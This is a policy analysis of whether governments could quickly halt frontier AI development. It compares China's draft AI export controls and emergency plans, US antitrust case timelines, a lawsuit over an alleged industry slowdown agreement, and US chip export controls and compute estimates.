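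Other advanced models would fall into the restricted category if their developer used at least 10^26 computing operations, if they had at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), or if they ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Rong (2026) lists these tests in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, along with separate tests for agents, such as the ability to break a job into 20 or more steps or to coordinate 60 or more agents at once.

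The controls would have broad exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would also exempt any technology already public through an open-source release or an academic paper.

| Model | Test it meets | Public weights | Effect of the draft |
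|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Open version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Top ten, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |

The exemption applies to what companies have already released. For new releases, officials seem to want advance notice. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Officials could presumably stop an open-weight release by holding up its registration, but only before the weights went online. In July, Reuters reported that authorities were talking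 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

None of this restricts training inside China. A company could train a model ten times larger than the threshold as long as the technology stayed in the country. But the draft defines a frontier model, and Chinese officials could reuse that definition, which they would need if they ever ordered a company to stop training one.

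### Emergency plans

China's leaders have begun to treat AI as a possible source of disasters. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as things to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI, which sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

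The guidelines follow the four phases of China's general Emergency Response Law. During prevention and preparedness, AI companies make plans and put safeguards in place. During monitoring and early warning, they watch users' questions and the model's answers, preferably with automated tools. During response and rescue, they have to contain the damage quickly after something has gone wrong. During recovery and reconstruction, they study how well they responded and use the lessons to prepare for the next incident.

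The loop leaves out much of what a government would need to halt a model. No agreed level of capability triggers the response phase. The compulsory tests before launch mainly concern content and security, so a company does not have to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. TC260 did tell companies, in a draft standard of February 2024, to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons.

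*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends filling this gap by having each developer write rules in advance that state which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It also suggests that developers suspend both public and internal access to critically dangerous models. This is a proposal, not a power that any Chinese agency holds. The official scheme, as the paper describes it, also doesn't name an agency that could order a company to stop a training run.

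The closest thing China has to a rule for halting AI development is voluntary. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. But Concordia surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of any risk evaluations. Regulators may see more than the public does, but if they don't, the government is as poorly placed to notice a dangerous model as it was to notice Ezubao's fraud.

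### How far the 2020–2022 campaign is a guide

China's government stopped Ant's listing and closed most of the tutoring industry. It could stop DeepSeek just as easily only if the authorities can act as decisively on AI, their tools work on AI training, the leadership accepts what China would lose, and an order can still contain what the companies have already made.

The political system has not changed much. Xi Jinping still leads the Party, and regulators can still summon executives at will. But several agencies share responsibility for AI. The CAC registers services, the NDRC and the commerce ministry review foreign takeovers, and the commerce and science ministries control technology exports. No agency is clearly in charge of training. In the earlier period, shared responsibility was one reason couriers and drivers got so little protection. China also has no general AI law. The national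 legislature included one in its plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Neither problem would delay a determined Politburo for long. It could put one agency in charge within a day, and it would not need a law, since it ended for-profit tutoring with a policy directive.

The old tools suit AI services much better than AI training, because stock exchanges and app stores can't interrupt training. If a company owns its data centres, officials would need its engineers to carry out an order to stop training and inspectors to confirm that they had. That is harder than removing an app, but China has only a handful of developers that can train frontier models, so it could probably put inspectors in all of them.

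The comparison is weakest in what Beijing would have to give up. It was willing to sacrifice the growth of the companies it restrained, and it wanted their money and engineers to move into fields such as AI. Stopping AI development would work against that goal.

Open-weight models are hard to withdraw once released. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the American website Hugging Face under a licence with few conditions, and no order from Beijing would remove the copies. Officials can still restrict who uses such software. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. They did not need its developers' help, but they were giving orders to organisations that the state already controlled. The copies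 matter most if an existing model turns out to be dangerous. They would not prevent Beijing from stopping work on the next model, although other developers could go on improving the old weights.

### Would Beijing want to?

Chinese official documents have become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. The September 2025 update to TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The update also called for more agreement on tackling that risk together. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read it as official recognition that AI systems inevitably pick up knowledge in training that could help people build weapons. Xi's call for early warning and emergency response had come five months earlier, at a Politburo study session.

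Chinese agencies wait for signals from top leaders, as SAMR did before it raided Alibaba, and Xi's call is such a signal. But neither his call nor TC260's framework commits Beijing to stopping any AI development. Xi asked for monitoring and emergency plans, which are ways of making AI safer while development continues, and the framework is voluntary guidance.

The pressure to promote AI is older and stronger than the pressure to restrain it. The government's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry, services and public administration. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the rules that look restrictive mainly help the industry, because they show companies what the government intends and coordinate support for them. Zhang includes local AI legislation in this argument and finds that such rules do little to protect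 the public. Cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou compete to be centres of AI, so their governments would probably lobby against a long halt. A halt in China alone would also let American companies extend their lead, though China would lose much less if American developers had to stop too.

### Could Beijing halt training quickly?

Beijing has far more leverage over private companies than Washington does, but an essay in the Cairo Review mostly argues that it would rather steer its leading AI companies than take them over. In a crisis, the essay predicts tighter licensing, mandatory government access, control over compute and direct administrative instructions, with formal seizure only as a last resort. It calls the common assumption in Washington that Beijing could take over these companies overnight "both partly true and mostly misleading". An instruction would be enough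 to pause a training run, so the essay still supports the view that Beijing could act fast.

It raises doubts about what would happen next, because Chinese developers depend on elite engineers, open research networks and the freedom to experiment. A company that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. This is a good argument against nationalisation but a weaker one against a pause of a month or two, because researchers who would leave a state-run laboratory might well wait out a short interruption.

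The essay lists five situations in which Beijing might take harder measures:

- a company becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance;
- a model causes a major safety or political incident;
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan;
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives do not match the state's;
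- Chinese companies escape control over compute, for example by training abroad.

Only the major incident gives Beijing an obvious reason to stop training. In most of the other cases, it would increase its control over the companies so that they served the state better, and an American breakthrough would probably lead it to push them to go faster. A government can therefore gain more control over its AI developers without becoming more likely to halt them.

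Analysts also disagree about how Beijing tends to go wrong. The Cairo Review predicts gradual over-steering, with layers of supervision that increasingly burden companies, and describes chaotic late intervention as more of an American risk. Zhang's account of the internet companies describes long neglect followed by an excessive reaction. The early registration rules fit the first view, because regulators were involved in generative AI almost from the start. But those rules deal mainly with content. Officials are promoting the industry without requiring anyone to measure the worst risks from dangerous capabilities, which is close to the pre-2020 situation Zhang describes.

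If Zhang is right, a serious incident could bring a very fast halt, possibly broader than the danger justified. Beijing could probably take a chatbot offline within days. With a clear order from the Politburo, it could probably pause large training runs at its leading developers within weeks, though this is much less certain because it has never tried. Restraining a model would be harder if it had not yet hurt anyone and its dangers would show up only in tests that no Chinese rule requires.

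## Why antitrust cases rarely stop a company quickly

China's competition authority fined Alibaba 107 days after raiding it. The closest American equivalent is a suit under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals. These suits usually take years, and the company mostly carries on its business in the meantime. The US government has used them to try to break up AT&T, Microsoft, Google and Meta. It has succeeded only with AT&T, and that took just over nine years.

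### Where the time goes

Two federal agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), bring these cases. The FTC used to be more independent, but a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A president can therefore probably get either agency to file a case sooner, but cannot make a judge decide it faster.

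A case begins with an investigation, in which officials demand internal documents and interview customers and rivals. The Justice Department spent more than a year on this before it sued Google over its search engine. After the government files its complaint, the company normally asks the judge to dismiss it. Judge James Boasberg threw out the FTC's first complaint against Meta in June 2021 because the FTC had alleged too little to show that Meta had a monopoly. He let a revised version go ahead in January 2022.

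The longest stage is usually discovery, when each side obtains the other's documents and questions its witnesses under oath. Nearly three years passed between the complaint and the trial in the Google case, and more than four in Meta's. The Google trial took about ten weeks in the autumn of 2023, but Judge Amit Mehta did not rule until August 2024.

After a court rules that a company broke the law, it still has to decide what the company must change. Mehta held a separate hearing on remedies and decided on them thirteen months after his first ruling. Either side can then appeal, which often takes another year or more, and judges can suspend a remedy until the appeal is over.

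Courts move slowly in these cases because a judge has to define the market, decide whether the company dominates it, and distinguish unlawful tactics from the success of a better product. A mistake could punish a company for serving its customers well. But a slow procedure that examines what a company has already done to its rivals is very poorly suited to a danger that may arrive within months.

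### Four cases, from AT&T to Meta

| Case | Complaint | Trial opens | Ruling on liability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1981 | None, because the parties settled in January 1982 | Break-up on 1 January 1984 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | October 1998 | April 2000, against Microsoft | Break-up order of June 2000 reversed in June 2001; settlement in November 2001 |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2023 | August 2024, against Google | Limits on conduct, September 2025; both sides have appealed |
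| Meta | December 2020 | April 2025 | November 2025, for Meta | FTC has appealed |

AT&T ran the telephone service for most Americans and also made the equipment. AT&T and the government spent about three years arguing over whether a court or the telecommunications regulator should judge the company's conduct. The case ended in the only successful break-up on the list, which AT&T agreed to partly because the settlement let it enter the computer business in exchange for giving up its local telephone companies.

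The Microsoft case shows that a judge can move much faster, but also that skipping a step can get the order overturned. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson opened the trial five months after the complaint, limited each side to a dozen witnesses at first, and ordered a break-up just over two years after the complaint. The appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out the break-up order because Jackson had refused to hold a proper hearing on the remedy, which would have taken time, and had secretly talked to reporters. The appeals judges also remarked that roughly six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, which seemed like an eternity in the computer industry.

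In the Google case, Judge Mehta rejected the Justice Department's request to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine. The ruling came almost five years after the complaint, enough time for about sixteen doublings by the 110-day measure of AI progress.

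The dispute is still going on in late 2026. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop the payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), while Google wants the finding reversed. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The same court took about four months after the hearing to decide the Microsoft appeal, so a decision before spring 2027 would be quick. Meanwhile, the parties are back in the trial court arguing about what the remedies require, and Google accuses the enforcers of going beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

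The FTC wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram, in 2012, and WhatsApp, in 2014. It lost because Judge Boasberg found that Meta did not have a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever its position had been earlier. TikTok had grown enormously while the case was pending, and people had come to use Facebook and Instagram largely for videos from strangers. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The delay probably helped Meta win. In October 2026 the FTC was still trying to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

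In a third recent break-up case, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its dominant ad-placement technology but rejected a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The two agencies have now won none of their three attempts to break up major technology companies, by the count in Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

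### What competition law can do faster

Merger review is much quicker than a monopoly case because the companies have to wait for the government. US law requires the parties to a large merger to notify the agencies and wait before closing the deal, usually for 30 days at first and much longer if officials ask for more information. Delay hurts the companies because financing can expire and staff can leave.

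In September 2020 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose designs are in most of the world's smartphones, for $40 billion. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened long investigations. The FTC sued in December 2021, and the companies abandoned the deal about ten weeks later, before any court had ruled. The process took seventeen months, but Nvidia never gained control of Arm. Nvidia kept designing and selling its own chips during that time, so the regulators stopped the acquisition without slowing Nvidia's existing business. Blocking mergers would not restrain an AI developer that builds its own models and doesn't buy other companies.

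Competition authorities can also order interim measures, which require a company to change its conduct before a case is finished. In 2019, 112 days after opening formal proceedings, the European Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend exclusivity clauses in its contracts. That delay was almost exactly one doubling time, but the order was the Commission's first of its kind in 18 years. American judges can issue preliminary injunctions. In December 1997, less than two months after the Justice Department asked, a judge ordered Microsoft to stop tying its browser to Windows, but an appeals court overturned the order the following June.

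In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. It acted quickly, about a month after widening an existing investigation to cover the terms. The order made more chatbots available to more people.

Companies sometimes change their behaviour because a case is pending. In June 1969, five months after the Justice Department sued it, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its computers. By the time the government dropped the suit in 1982, without a judgment, independent software companies had gained a market. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced IBM's decision, since the company also had commercial reasons for it.

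### Did the case restrain Microsoft anyway?

Many people who accept that the attempt to break up Microsoft failed still think the case worked. The settlement obliged Microsoft to share technical information with makers of rival software and barred it from punishing computer manufacturers that promoted rival products. A court oversaw its compliance until 2011. On this view, the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google as it had crushed Netscape, an early browser company.

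Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust lawsuit against Microsoft had distracted him, and that without it people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Google's Android. But Gates has an obvious interest in blaming the government for a commercial failure, and other large companies missed the shift to smartphones without being on trial. Microsoft also kept growing. Its annual revenue more than doubled between 1998 and 2004, its browser had over 90 per cent of the market in the early 2000s, and it released Windows XP a week before the settlement.

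The antitrust case against Microsoft probably made the company more careful about how it treated rivals. There is little sign that it slowed Microsoft's software development, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Even if the case slowed Microsoft substantially, it also made room for Google and Apple, which then developed search engines and smartphones at great speed, so it would not have reduced computing overall.

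### What happened when AT&T had to share its patents

The best evidence that antitrust can speed up technology comes from an earlier case against AT&T. The Justice Department sued in 1949 because AT&T bought nearly all its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents without royalties and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

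Martin Watzinger and colleagues studied the effects of the 1956 decree in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The decree covered 7,820 patents, many from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, which invented the transistor. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so the economists counted how often other companies cited the Bell patents before and after 1956, then compared the result with citations of similar patents outside the decree. Citations of the Bell patents rose, by about 17 per cent over the first five years according to a working version of the study, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

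The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. AT&T still controlled the telephone network and bought from its own subsidiary, so newcomers could use its patents for free but had nobody to sell telephone equipment to. The economists concluded that compulsory licensing works only where the dominant company cannot keep others out of the market. Citations measure innovation imperfectly, and the study covers one unusually inventive company. But because the study compared AT&T's patents with similar ones, a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

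The decree kept AT&T out of the commercial computer business for more than 25 years, but other companies still advanced computing quickly, partly by using AT&T's inventions.

### Why more competition may mean a faster race

Antitrust law treats slower innovation as a harm to customers, and its usual remedies help rivals catch up by giving them data, patents or a way to reach users. Applied to a frontier developer, these remedies would produce more companies near the frontier, each with reason to fear the others. Mehta's decision in the Google case already aims to protect competition in AI. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app so that Google could not shut rivals out of chatbot distribution as it had in search.

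Breaking up a leading AI company could slow frontier development for a while. Training a frontier model costs so much that only very large companies can pay for it, and the successors might not be able to afford the next one. But the investors who fund these companies would probably fund the successors too, and any delay would come years after the complaint. A break-up would also leave a government with more companies to watch if it later wanted a halt.

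Antitrust can change how many companies take part in the commercial race that Karpf criticises, but it does not supply rules to restrain them.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement

Antitrust law can also hinder companies that want to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is close to the textbook example. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled that year.

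A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is bad for safety.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under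 competition, and that this makes their subscriptions worth less. They also cite as evidence the July appeal, in which employees of several developers acknowledged that competition pressures companies not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between companies to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Public statements in favour of an idea are not obviously a commitment to carry it out, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence that the companies promised each other something. They will also have to show that subscribers were harmed. The suit may well fail on these points, but it can still make company lawyers nervous about the next joint meeting, especially since successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

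### Waiver, exemption or guidance

Amodei had foreseen the problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to allow them through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work.

Both can be right, because they are talking about somewhat different things. A developer can test its own models, publish the results and admit outside inspectors without consulting a competitor. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Law360 summarises the view of a lawyer, Miller, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For example, swapping warnings about a dangerous flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.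 But a developer that fears losing ground wants to know that its rivals will slow down too, and a mutual promise to slow down is the kind of agreement with the greatest legal risk.

Washington has been mostly hostile to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, since together these could protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes companies seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Senator Josh Hawley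 ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

Not everyone in Congress has been opposed, however. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill at one stage of negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

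Antitrust specialists tend to oppose a formal exemption but think guidance from the agencies would help. Most members of a panel took this view when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, questioned them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another thought guidance would be easier to withdraw than a statute once the technology had moved on. A third wanted the government to regulate the developers directly, saying their conduct had shown that they would not put safety first. The answers are anonymous and the panel is not a representative sample, but its members held quite different views of the law.

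The guidance they prefer does not yet exist. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term, and the agencies only began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A company with a specific proposal could get an answer sooner by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over the planned arrangement.

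Such a letter would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Only Congress can reliably protect companies from their suits. That is the best argument for an exemption, and it is mostly missing from the panel's answers. A law that set the pace directly would avoid the problem, because companies that separately obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, so for now the developers can slow down separately or accept the legal risk of doing it together.

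## Chip export controls as a brake on foreign AI developers

The US government needed almost five years to win limits on Google's conduct, but it can send a company a letter that stops it from exporting a chip that same day. Export controls also affect developers abroad, whom American regulators can rarely summon or inspect. Since 2022 the United States has used them to limit how many advanced AI chips Chinese companies can get. The controls can slow AI development in China only by making compute scarcer and more expensive, because they do not forbid anyone there to train a model.

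### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists the goods that sellers may not ship to certain countries without a licence. When a company applies for one, BIS either decides case by case or starts from a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost always refuse.

Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance, a score calculated by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100, Nvidia's best AI chip of 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800.

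Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The US government therefore also claims authority, under the foreign direct product rule, over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or machinery. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machinery, so even a Taiwanese factory needs an American licence to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer. BIS extended its controls on foreign-made products in December 2024.

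A new rule can take months to write, but BIS can act faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for a given export. The letter takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, and the public may learn of it only when the company tells its investors. In November 2024, BIS used such a letter to stop TSMC from shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, after investigators had found a TSMC chip inside a product from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

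### Redesigned chips, 2022 to 2023

The US government first imposed the controls through letters to individual companies. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $400 million of sales that quarter. On 7 October, BIS released a rule that covered every seller, along with controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

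The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the processing power, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Slower connections hinder training, which requires thousands of chips to work together, but good engineers can partly work around them.

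BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. It also began to count performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, sellers also had to notify the government about certain chips just below the limit, and the licence requirement applied to companies headquartered in the targeted countries, wherever in the world they were located. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its main AI chips.

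Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began. The H20 was much worse than the H100 at training, but it moved data in and out of memory faster, which made it good at running trained models.

| Chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
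| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

### The H20 order and its price

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers for it, so it took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

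Nvidia could afford this. Its revenue in the quarter when the order came was $44 billion, 69 per cent more than a year earlier, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. A supplier that depended on China for half its sales would have suffered far more, and would probably have lobbied much harder.

The order lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. But withdrawing the order did not restore the trade. Chinese officials had begun to discourage companies from buying the H20, citing security, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Beijing also had good reason to doubt that any American supply would last.

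### Stronger chips and overseas data centres

In early December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* implemented the decision by moving the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the chips first enter the United States, where the importer pays a 25 per cent tariff, and then go to China. The government presumably chose an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Within about eight months, the government had gone from blocking the H20 to offering licences for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's score.

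Chinese companies could also obtain compute outside China. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and added a control on the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. This decision left it unclear whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences, and Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether some subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences.

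BIS (2026) answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, nobody knows how many chips had left in the meantime. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

A Chinese developer could also rent time on someone else's chips over the internet. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) argued that the United States would eventually have to restrict such access if it wanted to keep China from frontier AI. BIS restricted it in November with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS (2026). In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) traced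 the power to skip advance comment to a 2018 export control law.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute counts as significant when the chips serving such customers have a combined score above 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. BIS counts data centres that share resources over a network together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. The licence requirement also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

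BIS also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks chips might be diverted from those countries. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework, including the control on model weights.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS is therefore relying on the operators' need for more American chips rather than switching anything off itself. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier deals could be contested, so lawsuits are possible.

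### How much compute Chinese developers have

Estimates of the American lead over China in compute are fairly consistent. *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, at roughly seven to one.

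China cannot yet make up the shortfall with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip also has only about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of compute is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. According to testimony by Feith, who supports the controls, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put Huawei's production at only 1 to 2 per cent of total US production.

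Huawei's largest sites are correspondingly modest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and from that the number of chips inside. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

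These conversions are rough. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C at about three quarters of an H100, while Somala and Bye rate its newer chip at half, presumably because the two comparisons measure different kinds of arithmetic. But no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

Rented compute matters more than any single Chinese site. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that remote access would give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 Huawei 910C chips up to March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s at their conversion rate. The remote-access forecast predates the November rule, which targets rented compute.

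Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

Chinese companies have mostly confirmed that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Feith reports similar public statements by leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. Companies have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it excuses disappointing results and helps them ask for state support. But they also have reason to reassure investors. Tencent's president, for example, said in May 2025 that the company's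 chip stockpile would last for several more generations of models.

### The gap between models

If the controls were working, one might expect Chinese models to fall further behind. The usual evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

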